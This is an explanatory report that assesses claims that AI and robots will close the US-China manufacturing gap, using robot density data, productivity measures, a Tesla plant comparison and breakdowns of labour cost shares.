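# How Reliable Are Claims That AI Can Replace Skilled Workers in Manufacturing?

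## What is claimed about AI and the manufacturing gap?

The manufacturing gap is the difference in scale and cost between China and high-wage countries such as the United States, which produce goods on a smaller scale and usually at a higher cost. These countries also have fewer industrial robots (programmable machine arms and similar factory devices) and fewer skilled factory workers. Some technologists, investors and policy writers say that artificial intelligence (AI) will close the gap by running factories better, guiding inexperienced workers through skilled jobs, or controlling robots that do those jobs.

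Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology and works at Stanford, reports the bluntest version of the claim in his *2025 letter*. Someone at a party in San Francisco told him that nobody had to worry about the future of manufacturing any more because "AI will solve it for us." He heard much the same about climate change at another party. Wang says he is not sceptical of AI, but he doubts that one country could use it to gain a decisive lead, since Chinese AI labs are not years behind American ones and would probably follow closely. He also notes that Chinese companies have been putting AI into robots and manufacturing lines.

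### Who makes the claim, and what they stand to gain

Most people who have written about the subject argue that AI will matter enormously in factories, but that the United States will lose out unless it acts.

In *America Cannot Lose the Robotics Race*, written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Casado and Neuberger (2025) expect AI to produce robots that can do a wide variety of jobs. They expect the country with the most robots, which they say is China, to pull ahead because robots at work generate the data that train better robots. They want lighter regulation and a robot supply chain that the United States shares with its allies. The firm makes money when technology companies grow, and it notes beneath the essay that it has not independently verified information from third parties.

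Robot makers have the most direct interest in these claims. Beard (2026), in *Testimony of Evan Beard*, told a House subcommittee that buying hardware from China is generally "5 to 10 times cheaper" than making it in the United States, and attributed this to Chinese investment in robotics as well as lower wages. Beard runs Standard Bots, which makes robots that a worker can set up without writing code. He asked Congress for tax credits, grants, cheap loans and multi-year government purchase commitments. His explanation may be right, but it also favors his company's product. Suppliers to robot makers make similar claims. NVIDIA (2025) announced that manufacturers were using its software to build robotic factories and "help overcome labor shortages". Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called robots "AI immigrants" for the manufacturing floor, as Tom's Hardware reported from a trade show in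 January 2026.

Think tanks frame the issue as rivalry between states. Hudson Institute's *Embodied AI* predicts a "considerable economic advantage" for whichever nation dominates AI in physical machines over the next decade, and recommends subsidies at home, export controls and a ban on Chinese robots. *Why The United States Needs Robots to Rebuild*, a blog post by a research intern at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, goes further, claiming that "only robotics" can deliver the speed, precision and scale that American industry needs. Neither institute sells robots, but both work on national strategy, and stories about a race tend to help get strategies funded.

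The most ambitious version of the claim comes from researchers who study AI-driven growth. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do human work at a competitive cost, and calculates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year. Binder has no product to sell, but he investigates catastrophic risks from AI at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, so he has a professional stake in the subject being important.

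Economists who study factories tend to be more careful. Helper (2026), who spoke at the same hearing as Beard, agreed in *Written Testimony* that robots could cut direct labour costs and bring some production home. But she said the gains depend on how firms introduce them, and are more likely where robots add to workers' skills than where robots replace workers.

### Four claims in one

"AI will solve it" bundles together four claims, and each needs its own evidence:

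1. AI software raises output from existing plants.
2. AI guidance lets inexperienced people do skilled work.
3. AI-driven robots do the physical work themselves.
4. The gains are large enough, and one-sided enough, to close the gap with China.

A country could gain better software, better-guided novices and capable robots without narrowing the gap if its rival adopted the same things. Robots could also fall short of expectations while software proves useful. Testing these claims requires a few measures that are easy to confuse.

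### The measures in one small factory

A hypothetical factory has ten workers who make 100,000 steel brackets a year. Each works 2,000 hours at a cost of $30 an hour, so labour costs $600,000. Steel, power and outside services cost $800,000. The machines cost $400,000, including wear and a normal return for the owner. The total is $1.8 million, so the unit cost (the full cost of making one item) is $18, which is also the selling price.

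Value added is the value of the factory's output minus the cost of the materials and services it bought, which here is $1.8 million less $800,000, or $1 million. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), in *Office of Productivity and Technology*, defines labour productivity as output per hour worked, which here is 5 brackets, or $50 of value added, an hour. Total factor productivity (TFP) compares output with all inputs combined, each weighted by its share of cost.

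Now suppose the owner buys two robots, at $120,000 a year with installation, and two workers retire. Alternatively, the owner achieves a software-only gain by paying $20,000 a year for scheduling software that gets 10 percent more brackets out of the same machines and people.

| | Before | Two robots | Software only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets per year | 100,000 | 100,000 | 110,000 |
| Hours worked | 20,000 | 16,000 | 20,000 |
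| Materials and services | $800,000 | $800,000 | $880,000 |
| Labour | $600,000 | $480,000 | $600,000 |
| Machines and software | $400,000 | $520,000 | $420,000 |
| Brackets per hour | 5 | 6.25 | 5.5 |
| Unit cost | $18.00 | $18.00 | $17.27 |
| Change in TFP | – | about 0 | about +4% |

With the robots, labour productivity rises by 25 percent, but the bracket costs the same as before because labour per bracket falls from $6.00 to $4.80 while machines per bracket rise from $4.00 to $5.20. In the BLS's accounting, labour productivity can grow because TFP grows or because each hour of work uses more capital, and here all of the growth comes from capital. A press release could truthfully announce a 25 percent gain in productivity, but a customer comparing prices with a Chinese supplier would see no change.

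The software raises labour productivity by 10 percent but lowers the unit cost by only 4 percent, because each extra bracket still needs $8 of steel, power and services.

Robot density, the number of industrial robots in use per 10,000 manufacturing employees, is the measure politicians and journalists like best. The bracket factory's robot density goes from zero to 2,500, about twice that of South Korea, the world leader, but its customers save nothing. The measure also depends heavily on how well a country counts its workers. Casado and Neuberger write that China overtook the United States in robot density in 2021, as does the Hudson Institute. But the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), using updated Chinese workforce data, now gives 166 for China and 307 for the United States in 2024.

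### What would support or sink each claim

GE Appliances is a typical example of a company using software in existing plants. Hsu (2026), in *Made in America*, describes camera systems that detect errors on the assembly lines of the company's cooking appliance plant in Georgia. Good evidence would come from comparing plants that installed such a system with similar plants that had not yet done so, and weighing the gain against the cost of cameras, data work and staff time. The claim fails if the gain disappears in that comparison, or if the plant's slowest machine was already running at full capacity. The saving also depends on how much of the total cost the software affects. The Hudson Institute repeats an estimate by the consultancy Deloitte that AI-based maintenance forecasts could save companies up to 30 percent on upkeep. If upkeep makes up a twentieth of the bracket's $18 cost, saving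 the full 30 percent would reduce that cost by 27 cents.

The claim about guidance calls for a randomised trial in which some novices use an AI assistant, others have the usual manual and supervisor, and inspectors judge the finished work without knowing which group produced it. The trial should include machine faults that no manual covers. Much of what experienced workers know is process knowledge, practical know-how that few people write down, and Helper points out that shop-floor workers have knowledge from physical proximity that engineers lack. If novices with an assistant manage the routine steps but get stuck at the first unfamiliar fault, the assistant has replaced little more than the manual.

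Helper also calls the problem a "wage shortage as much as a skills shortage". In 2024, a quarter of America's 9 million production workers earned less than $18 an hour, the starting wage at Walmart. Guidance doesn't directly help a firm whose trained workers leave for retail jobs, but it could help indirectly if it raised output per worker enough for the firm to pay better.

Claims about robots have become bolder. An August article in Fortune (2026) describes AI-driven machines that can grind, sand, coat and assemble even when every part is slightly different, which older robots could not handle. Testing this claim would take months of work at a paying customer's site, with records of parts per hour, rejects, human interventions and the full cost, including installation. Binder estimates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker would pay for itself in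 six weeks. If the bracket factory could buy two such robots and write them off over four years, they would cost $15,000 a year instead of $120,000, and the bracket would drop to $16.95. The claim fails if the robots need constant human help, or if setting them up takes the same scarce workers they were meant to replace. The second problem already exists. 凤凰网's *美国急着工厂自动化，美国专家：还是赶不上中国* (2026), a Chinese summary of *Financial Times* reporting, reports that North American companies ordered nearly 11,000 robots in the third quarter of 2026, 25 percent more than a year earlier, while the technicians who install and maintain them were scarcer than workers in almost any other skilled trade.

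Closing the gap is the hardest of the four claims to establish, because it depends on how large the savings are and on what China does. At Beard's lower figure, a Chinese price one fifth of the American one, a rival would sell the $18 bracket for $3.60. The software gain brings the American bracket down to $17.27. Even if the factory paid no wages and got its robots free, the bracket would still cost $12. That remaining cost includes other companies' labour, in steel mills and machine shops, so matching the Chinese price would require savings throughout the supply chain. Binder's scenario includes such savings, because he assumes that machines take over every stage of physical production. Helper makes a smaller claim that is easier to meet, that cheaper labour per unit would make domestic production sensible for a broader range of products.

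To tell whether a rise in American productivity has narrowed the gap, someone must also measure Chinese costs for the same goods over the same years. Robert Atkinson of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, another think tank, told the *Financial Times* that the United States needs two to three times its present robot automation within five to eight years, or it may lose more of its manufacturing share to China. Cheung's *The Deployment Gap* describes a nationwide Chinese programme, launched in June 2026, to move humanoid robots out of laboratories and into factories, warehouses and other workplaces. The growth researchers Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discuss whether authoritarian countries might lose the race to AGI and still win industrial dominance.

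### How far to trust each kind of evidence

Company demonstrations deserve the least trust on cost, because the company picks the task and the moment, and outsiders don't see the failed attempts. A demonstration can still show that a task is possible, as when one robot sands an irregular part. Promises about volume are even weaker, and promoters sometimes admit it. For example, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Elon Musk predicts 'agonizingly slow' Cybercab and Optimus rollout* that Musk expected a slow rollout of Optimus, the humanoid robot his company Tesla is developing.

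Surveys cover more firms, but they record opinions. Adopters are judging their own purchases, and firms that have closed do not reply. The questions can also leave the cause of a problem unclear. In a 2024 survey of more than 200 manufacturers by the Manufacturing Institute and Deloitte, over 65 percent named recruiting and retaining workers as their main challenge. Beard and others take such answers as evidence of a shortage of people, while Helper takes them as evidence of a shortage of people willing to work for the wages offered. The survey does not show which interpretation is right.

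Comparing firms that adopt robots with firms that don't looks more rigorous but can be just as misleading. Beard cites a University of Minnesota study of thousands of American manufacturers from 2010 to 2022, in which firms that adopted robots grew jobs by 15 percent more than firms that did not. He concludes that the robots made them more competitive. They may have, but firms with full order books are also the most likely to buy robots, and they would have hired more people anyway. The difference in job growth does not show which explanation is right.

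Econometric studies, which apply statistics to the records of many firms or industries, are more trustworthy when they address this problem directly. The best find a reason for adoption that is unrelated to a firm's own prospects, such as a subsidy that one region offered and its neighbour did not. Even so, an average of published estimates may be too high, because journals publish striking or expected results more readily than dull ones, a tendency known as publication bias. Studies from a technology's early years may instead underestimate its gains. Helper quotes the economist Erik Brynjolfsson's observation that the biggest gains from a powerful technology usually arrive only after firms have reorganised work and retrained people. Economists call this pattern of early disruption and later gains the J-curve. Even a careful study of the robots of 2015 cannot measure what the robots of 2026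 can do.

Growth models work out what would follow if certain assumptions held. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) assumes that some physical tasks are bottlenecks, meaning roughly that output cannot grow without limit unless more of the task is done too or each extra unit of it becomes ever more valuable. If one essential bottleneck is impossible to automate, human labour persists in that model however much computing power the economy has. Binder assumes that machines can do all the physical work, and gets an economy that doubles yearly. He contrasts this with a widely cited estimate that AI will add about 1 percent to American GDP over a decade, which he says comes from assuming that AI essentially stays at its 2023 abilities. The algebra may be sound in all of these cases, but most of the gap between 1 percent a decade and a doubling every year comes from what each author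 assumes machines will be able to do, and the evidence for that has to come from factories.

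## How large is the gap in robots, workers and output?

Chinese factories installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025 and American factories installed almost 38,500, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, a summary of its annual report for 2026. Chinese installations rose 20 percent from 2024, and their share of the world total grew from 54 to 59 percent. American installations rose 12 percent, which moved the United States past Japan into second place.

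China's car industry installed 78,900 robots, twice as many as all of American manufacturing, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). Electronics factories installed 96,400, and makers of metal goods and machinery installed 78,700, up 44 percent. Chinese robot makers supplied 195,000 of the robots installed in China. Their share of the home market fell from 57 to 55 percent because foreign suppliers' sales there grew faster than theirs.

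China also has about five times as many factory robots at work as the United States. It had 2,027,000 at the end of 2024, according to IFR's *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025), or about 44 percent of the world's total. The United States had roughly 400,000, an estimate based on its robot density and the size of its factory workforce. China now adds nearly as many robots each year as American factories have in total.

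### Why China's robot density fell from 470 to 166

For a while China also seemed to lead the United States in robots per worker. IFR's *Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years* (2024) gave China 470 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees in 2023, third in the world behind South Korea and Singapore. Germany had 429, Japan 419 and the United States 295.

In the blog post *China's Robot Density is Overstated*, Michael found the mistake by calculating how many workers each country's robot density implies. If China's 1.76 million robots amount to 470 per 10,000 workers, it has only about 37 million factory workers. But China's 2023 census found 105 million manufacturing employees, plus 18 million self-employed people. The same calculation gives 12.9 million workers for the United States, which matches the official payroll count, and a figure close to the official one for Japan.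 Michael traced the 37 million to a line in China's statistical yearbook for "urban non-private units", a category left over from the planned economy that omits private companies and rural ones.

The current figures, 166 for China and 307 for the United States, date from April 2026, when IFR adopted new data from China's National Bureau of Statistics. Robotics 24/7's *IFR report* (2026) gives the resulting world ranking for 2024. South Korea leads with 1,220, and Germany (449) and Japan (446) are also ahead of the United States, which is eighth. China is 22nd.

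| | Robots in use in China | Factory workers | Robots per 10,000 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFR's old figure, for 2023 | 1.76 million | about 37 million | 470 |
| Michael's estimate, for 2023 | 1.76 million | 105 million | 167 |
| IFR's new figure, for 2024 | 2.03 million | about 122 million | 166 |

China's robot density fell by almost two thirds while its stock of robots grew by 15 percent. With the old headcount, its 2024 density would have been more than 540. The correction to Chinese labour statistics did not affect the robot count, which IFR estimates using data from nearly all the world's robot suppliers. The correction did lower IFR's published world average, from 162 for 2023 to 132 for 2024, even though the number of robots rose that year.

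Michael's 167 and IFR's 166 agree partly by accident. Michael divided the robots of 2023 by employees only. IFR divided the larger stock of 2024 by a workforce of about 122 million. That is so close to the census total of 123 million that it probably includes the self-employed, whom the American payroll count leaves out. Dividing China's 2024 robots by its 105 million employees gives a fairer comparison, a density of 193, which is still well below 307.

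Many arguments kept using the old figure for China's robot density after it was outdated. As late as November 2025, *Unraveling China's Productivity Paradox* (Shan, 2025) put it 50 percent above the American one. Aaron Prather of the standards body ASTM International welcomed the correction but said people would have to "rethink how we see China as a robot power", according to *IFR reports robot density increase across Europe, Asia, and the Americas* (Demaitre, 2026). That applies only to robots per worker, since China's lead in total robots and yearly additions never depended on the number of workers.

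The American lead in robots per worker may not last. China's density rose by 17 percent in 2024 and America's by 4 percent, and at those rates China would catch up in about five years. It will probably take longer, because IFR expects Chinese installations to grow by only 5 to 10 percent a year through 2029, so each year's new robots will add proportionally less to a larger stock. Even if China scrapped no robots in 2025 and its workforce stayed the same size, its density could not have passed 195 by the end of that year. Interempresas' *La densidad de robots es mayor en Corea del Sur, Singapur y Alemania* reports that those three countries still lead IFR's latest ranking, published in November 2026. The United States remains behind Sweden, which Evertiq's *Bara fyra länder har mer robotiserad industri än Sverige* (2026) places fifth.

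### Robots compared with wages

The United States has more robots per worker than China, but less than twice as many. One would expect a much larger lead, because factories have more reason to buy robots where workers are expensive, and American factory workers earn five to six times as much as Chinese ones in dollars, by Shan's figures.

The bracket factory shows why wages matter. Its owner broke even because the two robots cost $120,000 a year, the same as the two workers they replaced. At Chinese wages, the workers would have cost $20,000 to $24,000 a year, so replacing them with the same robots at the same price would have lost the owner nearly $100,000 a year.

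The crudest way to adjust for this is to assume that robot density rises in proportion to wages. If China's density of 166 is normal for its wages, the US density should be between 830 and 1,000, but it is about a third of that. Relative to wages, China's robot density is therefore about three times that of the United States. With the old Chinese density of 470, the ratio would have been eight to nearly ten, so anyone who adjusted IFR's earlier figures for wages overstated China's lead almost threefold.

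Proportionality is only a rough rule, though. South Korea has four times the American density without paying four times the wages, which IFR attributes to its big electronics and car industries, the two largest customers for robots. China has both industries too. Robot prices also matter. If a robot and its installation cost a Chinese factory a fifth as much as an American one, the payback time would be about the same in both countries despite the difference in wages. Beard's testimony that Chinese hardware is generally 5 to 10 times cheaper would fit that, although he was comparing the cost of making hardware, not the cost of a working robot cell. The Chinese state has also promoted robots, and IFR's president, Jane Heffner, credits its national robotics strategy of the past ten years. American factories therefore have fewer robots than their labour costs would suggest, but the wage comparison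 can't show how many more would pay for themselves.

National averages also don't show where the robots are. Demaitre attributes the American ranking largely to carmakers. A density of 307 means about one robot for every 33 workers, and a country could reach it with a few car plants full of robots and many small shops that have none. The owner of a bracket factory with ten workers can learn very little from the national figure about what nearby competitors are using.

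### Output, and output per worker

China's lead in output is much smaller than its lead in new robots. Chinese manufacturers added about $4.7 trillion of value in 2023 and American manufacturers about $2.9 trillion, according to Shan, who chairs the Asian private equity firm PAG. That gives China around 30 percent of the world total and the United States a little under a fifth. But Shan says China makes as much as two thirds of the world's ships, electric vehicles, lithium batteries, commercial drones and solar panels, measured by physical output.

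China needs many more people to do this. Its 105 million manufacturing employees are eight times America's 12.9 million, before counting the self-employed. Value added per employee is about $45,000 in China, a fifth of the $225,000 in the United States. The old headcount of 37 million would have raised the Chinese figure to $127,000, more than half the American one. Using that headcount to calculate both robots per worker and output per worker would have made Chinese factories look heavily automated and fairly productive, because it leaves out most of the workers.

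Shan thinks, with good reason, that comparisons like this are badly misleading. Value added depends on prices, and the same product often costs more in the United States, partly because tariffs keep cheaper imports out. American statistics also count "factoryless" producers such as Apple and Nvidia as manufacturers, although other companies make their products, mostly abroad. China's statistics count only firms that make things in facilities they own or operate. Shan estimates that using the Chinese definition would reduce measured American manufacturing value added by 30 to 40 percent.

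The table below shows the comparison if he is right on both points. It doubles the Chinese figure, because the International Monetary Fund estimates that a dollar buys about twice as much in China, and cuts the American figure by the full 40 percent.

| Value added per employee, 2023 | China | United States | China as a share of the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| At market exchange rates | $45,000 | $225,000 | 20% |
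| After doubling China's for lower prices | $90,000 | $225,000 | 40% |
| After also cutting America's by 40 percent | $90,000 | $135,000 | 66% |

The cut is generous, since Shan's own figures for outsourced production, $700 billion to $1 trillion, equal 24 to 34 percent of the American total. Even after the cut, output per worker in China is two thirds of the American level. Shan would answer that prices of manufactured goods differ by far more than the IMF's average. But for output per worker to be equal, American factory goods would have to cost about three times as much as Chinese ones overall. Cement comes close, at $148 a ton in the United States and $55 in China, and the price gap for some drugs is much larger. But American steel costs only 75 percent more than steel on the world market, and a Tesla Model 3 costs a third to a half more in the United States than in China.

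Shan's main evidence is more direct. He compared physical output per worker in shipbuilding, steel, cement, solar modules and electric vehicles. Chinese workers made more in every industry, 2.4 times as much on average. When he measured value added, which reflects the lower Chinese prices, the ratio fell to 1.2.

Counting physical units avoids the problems with prices, and the result for these five industries is hard to dismiss. But they don't represent all of manufacturing. Shan picked industries with significant producers in both countries and a product that is easy to count, which leaves out aircraft, most machinery, medical devices and much else. Outside solar, the data come from the annual reports of listed companies, which tend to be bigger and better run than the typical Chinese factory. His steel comparison covers only integrated mills, which turn iron ore into steel. This compares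 like with like but leaves out most of the American industry, because two thirds of American steel comes from mini-mills that melt scrap.

Both results can be true, because the industries that worry China's competitors employ few of its workers. In *China Caught In "High-Technology/Low-Productivity Trap"*, an essay comparing China with the Japan of a few decades ago, Katz estimates that 1.5 percent of all Chinese workers make solar products, 0.7 percent make cars and car parts, and 0.2 percent make batteries. Manufacturing as a whole employs 18 percent, so these three industries account for only about 13 percent of factory workers. Companies within an industry also differ widely. Besides BYD, Geely and a dozen other strong carmakers, Katz counts about 230 more, nearly 100 of which sell fewer than 10,000 cars a year.

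American carmakers compete with the best Chinese factories rather than the average one, so "closing the gap" should be judged against the best. Those factories may already produce more per worker than American plants do.

### Tesla in Shanghai and California

The best-known example of such a plant is Tesla's in Shanghai. Wang writes that a worker there produces an average of 47 vehicles a year, compared with 20 at Tesla's Californian factory. He cites Tesla's disclosures and credits the calculation to Shan, whose figures for 2024 are slightly higher, with 20,000 workers making a million vehicles in Shanghai (50 each) and 22,000 making 464,000 in California (21 each). Wang says Chinese factories tend to be ahead on automation, and that this is "a big part of the reason" for the difference at Tesla.

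It's a better comparison than most, since one company runs both plants and both make the Model 3 and the Model Y. But several things other than automation could widen the difference:

- Volume. Car plants cannot easily shed workers when sales dip, so a bad year makes them look inefficient. In 2023 the Californian plant built about 560,000 vehicles with 20,000 workers, or 28 each. Set against Wang's 47 for Shanghai, that reduces the ratio from 2.4 to 1.7.
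- Models and buildings. The Californian plant was also making the Model S and Model X, in small numbers, in a factory that Tesla took over from Toyota and General Motors. Tesla built the Shanghai plant from scratch, about a decade later.
- Hours. Cars per worker is a different measure from cars per hour. If Shanghai's staff worked 25 percent longer, a ratio of 1.7 would become about 1.3.
- Work done in-house. A plant that makes its own seats or battery packs needs more people per car than one that buys them from a supplier next door, even if both work equally fast.

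The last item could not explain the whole gap by itself. To match Shanghai's 50 cars per worker, California would have needed only 9,300 people in 2024, so 12,700 of its 22,000 workers would have to be doing jobs that Shanghai leaves to suppliers, which is hard to believe. Together, the four items could explain a great deal. If volume and longer hours brought the ratio down to 1.3, the remaining gap would close with only about a quarter of California's workers making parts that Shanghai buys from suppliers. The figures for hours and in-house work are assumptions chosen to show how sensitive the ratio is, and the true values could be smaller.

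Shan answers the point about in-house work by reporting that Shanghai's workers are also twice as productive by value added, which excludes bought-in parts. This supports his case, but the figure is a little surprising. With Chinese prices 24 to 32 percent lower, 2.4 times as many cars per worker should bring in only 1.6 to 1.8 times as much revenue. Value added per worker can be double only if Shanghai keeps a larger share of each car's price after paying its suppliers. Cheap Chinese parts could explain that, as could sales to countries where Teslas cost more or an error in dividing the company's accounts between its plants.

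Shanghai is probably the more productive plant, though "twice as productive" is better read as the top of a range than as a measurement. Wang's explanation has less support. Neither he nor Shan gives the number of robots in either factory, and the average Chinese factory has fewer robots per worker than the average American one, according to the revised density figures. He may well be right about leading Chinese plants, where many of the new robots are going.

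Tesla owns both factories, so it can run the same software in each and move its best ideas from one to the other, and it has strong reasons to do so. If California still lags after years of that, much of the difference probably comes from things that are harder to copy, such as the layout of the building, the suppliers nearby and the hours people work. That is a reason to doubt that AI will close the gap.

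## How much of the cost gap is labour?

Factory workers' pay is a smaller part of the price of most goods than people in the debate suggest, although the price also covers the labour of many people outside the final factory. People who expect AI to close the gap are often thinking only of factory pay.

### Where each dollar goes

American factories shipped $6.08 trillion of goods in 2021. Douglas Thomas is an economist at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government laboratory. Thomas (2024), in *Annual Report on the U.S. Manufacturing Economy*, used a Census Bureau survey to work out where the money went:

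| | $ billion | Cents per dollar shipped |
|---|---|---|
| Materials, parts, contract work and goods for resale | 3,251.9 | 53.5 |
| Pay and benefits of all employees | 945.3 | 15.5 |
| Services, software, repairs and other expenses | 417.6 | 6.9 |
| New buildings and machines, including rental | 217.1 | 3.6 |
| Fuel and electricity | 89.2 | 1.5 |
| Remainder: depreciation, profit and changes in inventory | 1,158.4 | 19.1 |

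Capital is the hardest cost to estimate because the remainder combines wear on old machines with profit, part of which is the normal return that owners need to stay in business. Capital's full share is between 4 and 23 cents.

Direct labour, the pay of the people who physically make the product, is only part of the 15.5 cents. The rest pays managers, engineers and office staff and counts as overhead, as do most of the services. In 2001, production workers earned $343 billion of a $593 billion payroll, or 58 percent, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Annual Survey of Manufactures*. If that share still held in 2021, direct labour cost about 9 cents per dollar shipped. The amount for line workers alone would be lower, because the Census Bureau also counts maintenance and warehouse staff as production workers.

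### The ceiling on savings

Let *s* be direct labour's share of unit cost, *r* the fraction of that labour that machines replace, and *k* the cost of the new machines and software as a share of the old unit cost. Then:

new unit cost = old unit cost × (1 − *r* × *s* + *k*)

In the best case, free machines replace every worker (*r* = 1 and *k* = 0) and the unit cost falls by exactly *s*. Better robots can't lower it further unless they also reduce some other cost, such as scrap.

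With the national figure of 9 percent, a $100 product would cost $91 if free robots replaced every production worker, or $95.50 if the robots cost half as much as the workers. If managers, engineers and clerks were also replaced for free, the product would cost $84.50.

The ceiling varies a lot by industry. *Annual Survey of Manufactures* (Roman, Noh and colleagues, 2023) gives shipments and average pay for each branch of American manufacturing. Combined with Thomas's headcounts, these figures show that payroll, before benefits, was about 2 percent of shipments in petroleum and coal products, 8 percent in chemicals, 12 percent in transport equipment, 20 percent in fabricated metal and 24 percent in clothing. These percentages cover all employees, so the ceiling for direct labour alone is lower. The bracket factory, where labour is a third of the cost, could save a larger share of its costs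 by replacing workers than almost any real industry.

### Cars, batteries, solar panels and chips

Labour's share of revenue also limits how much of a price difference wages can explain. If a plant spends 12 percent of its revenue on pay, a foreign rival that paid its workers nothing would have a wage advantage of only 12 percent. Any price difference beyond that has to come from another cost.

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, compares Chinese and European costs for several products, and the chip analysts TechInsights compare costs in Taiwan and Arizona.

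| Product | Cost difference | Part due to wages at the plant | Main other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrol car, China and Germany | 30% lower in China | At most about half | Scale, suppliers, early subsidies |
| Battery cell, China and EU | 50 to 90% higher in the EU | Small | Scrap, downtime, scale, components |
| Solar polysilicon and wafers, China and EU | Varies by step | Less than a third | Electricity |
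| Chip wafer, Taiwan and Arizona | Under 10% higher in Arizona | 1.5 to 4 percentage points | Starting up a new plant |

The 30 percent difference for cars is an estimate from the IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026), not the result of taking cars apart and pricing their components. The IEA says labour costs in China are three to five times lower than in most advanced economies, and that energy is only 1 to 4 percent of the cost of making a car. If pay takes the same share of revenue in German car plants as in American transport equipment manufacturing, 12 percent or perhaps 15 with benefits, plant wages can explain at most half of the difference. The IEA gives scale as the central reason, since some Chinese electric car factories can make more than a million cars a year. It thinks subsidies and cheap loans helped firms reach that size but cannot explain the low prices by themselves.

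China's advantage is larger for electric cars because its batteries are cheaper, though how much cheaper is uncertain. In *Energy Technology Perspectives 2026* (2026), the IEA puts European production costs roughly 50 percent above China's, but also says that cutting EU costs by a third would close 80 percent of the gap, which implies a difference of about 70 percent. Transport & Environment (2026), a European clean-transport campaign group, puts the gap at 90 percent. Market prices differ less. In 2025, Chinese batteries were 35 percent cheaper than European ones and 30 percent cheaper than American ones, according to EcoPolitic's *The global battery market grew by 20%*, a news report on IEA data.

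The two organisations agree more about the cause. The IEA attributes over 40 percent of the battery cost gap to manufacturing efficiency, meaning less scrap, less downtime and more automation. Transport & Environment says that better efficiency, automation and more practised workers could shrink the gap from $41–43 per kilowatt-hour to about $14 by 2030, though that is a projection from a group that wants Europe to support its battery industry. Battery chemistry and suppliers also affect the gap. Chinese firms lead in lithium iron phosphate, a cheaper type of battery that made up only a little over 10 percent of EU electric car battery demand in 2025, according to the IEA. The IEA also reports that European and American battery plants import most of their components, mainly from China.

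To make solar panels, manufacturers melt polysilicon, slice it into wafers, and turn the wafers into cells and then modules. Energy is more than half the cost of making polysilicon, and European solar firms pay two to three times as much for electricity as their Chinese rivals. The IEA attributes 65 percent of the cost gap in polysilicon and wafers to energy and labour together. Labour is much the smaller of the two, so it must account for less than a third of the gap. In cells and modules, a third of the gap comes from energy prices and up to a fifth from the larger scale of Chinese plants.

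Solar prices are a poor guide to solar costs, however. The seven largest Chinese manufacturers lost a combined total of nearly $4 billion in 2024, and Chinese firms sometimes sold modules below cost. In the United States, tariffs have helped push module prices about 150 percent above those in other major markets. The gap between Chinese and American prices therefore reflects Chinese losses and American tariffs as well as any real difference in efficiency.

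The best-known comparison for chips is between two plants, in Arizona and Taiwan, run by TSMC, the world's leading maker of chips designed by other companies. In 2025, TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* estimated that processing a wafer, the silicon disc on which chips are made, costs TSMC less than 10 percent more in Arizona than in Taiwan. TechInsights based this estimate on its model of the cost of each machine and process step, which it sells to companies for use in negotiations with chip makers. Tom's Hardware's *Producing wafers at TSMC Arizona is only 10% more expensive* reports that American wages are about three times Taiwan's, but labour is less than 2 percent of the cost of a wafer.

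Even so, wages might explain a noticeable part of such a small difference. If labour is 2 percent of the cost in Taiwan, tripling wages adds 4 percent. If labour is instead 2 percent of the cost in Arizona, higher wages add only about 1.5 percent. Equipment accounts for more than two thirds of the cost, and its makers charge similar prices everywhere. According to TechPowerUp, TechInsights attributes most of the difference to the expense of starting a plant in an unfamiliar country with a new workforce, so the difference should shrink as the plant matures. The estimate covers only the wafer, which TSMC then flies back to Taiwan to cut, test and package.

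Financing costs probably explain little of the cost gap between the United States and China. Investors and lenders in China typically require a return of 5 to 6 percent, and capital is generally cheap in advanced economies too. Differences in financing costs matter more for poorer countries. The IEA calculates that a $1 billion plant, with its cost spread over 25 years, costs about $70 million a year at a 5 percent return and about $155 million at 15 percent. China may also save money by building plants faster, but the IEA's breakdown doesn't list construction time separately.

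### The labour inside the parts

These comparisons miss the wages that suppliers pay, which a factory records as part of the cost of components. Labour accounts for about 75 percent of the cost gap between China and Europe in wind turbine blades, which workers make largely by hand. It accounts for only about 10 percent in nacelles, the housings that hold the generator, because nearly all of the gap there comes from cheaper components. But the IEA points out that these components may be cheaper partly because the people who made them earn less.

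The best argument against treating 9 percent as the limit is that the 53.5 cents factories spend on materials and parts also pays for labour. It helps pay steelworkers, miners, truck drivers and accountants, as well as their employers' own suppliers. Automating the whole supply chain would save all of that labour too.

Value added can be used to estimate the total share of a product's price that goes to labour, including labour at suppliers. Every dollar of the price becomes value added at some stage of the supply chain, so if labour takes the same share of value added at every stage, it takes that share of the price. In American manufacturing in 2021, pay and benefits were 34 to 43 percent of value added, depending on which of Thomas's three estimates of value added one uses, and the middle estimate gives 38 percent. If suppliers pay out a similar share, about 38 cents of each dollar of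 the price pays for labour somewhere along the chain. That share is probably too low for professional services and too high for oil wells.

| Labour included | Share of the price | Price of a $100 product without it |
|---|---|---|
| Production workers at the plant | about 9% | $91 |
| All employees at the plant | about 15.5% | $84.50 |
| All employees along the supply chain | about 38% | $62 |

The total is four times the direct share, and it still omits the labour that went into the machines, which appears in these accounts as depreciation. Machine makers that automated would eventually sell cheaper machines, which would make the next round of automation cheaper too. Binder's scenario depends on this process running to completion, which would leave little in the price except land, raw materials, energy and profit.

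The supply-chain figure also makes wages a plausible explanation for much of the gap. Suppose American wages are five times China's and a Chinese worker produces two fifths to two thirds as much as an American one. Labour per unit then costs 30 to 50 percent as much in China, and if that holds along the whole supply chain, the average product should be 19 to 27 percent cheaper there. That is most of the 30 percent difference the IEA finds for petrol cars. Even if workers at every stage were unpaid, the price of an average product would fall by only 38 percent, so a difference as large as Beard's must come mostly from something other than wages, or apply only to unusual products.

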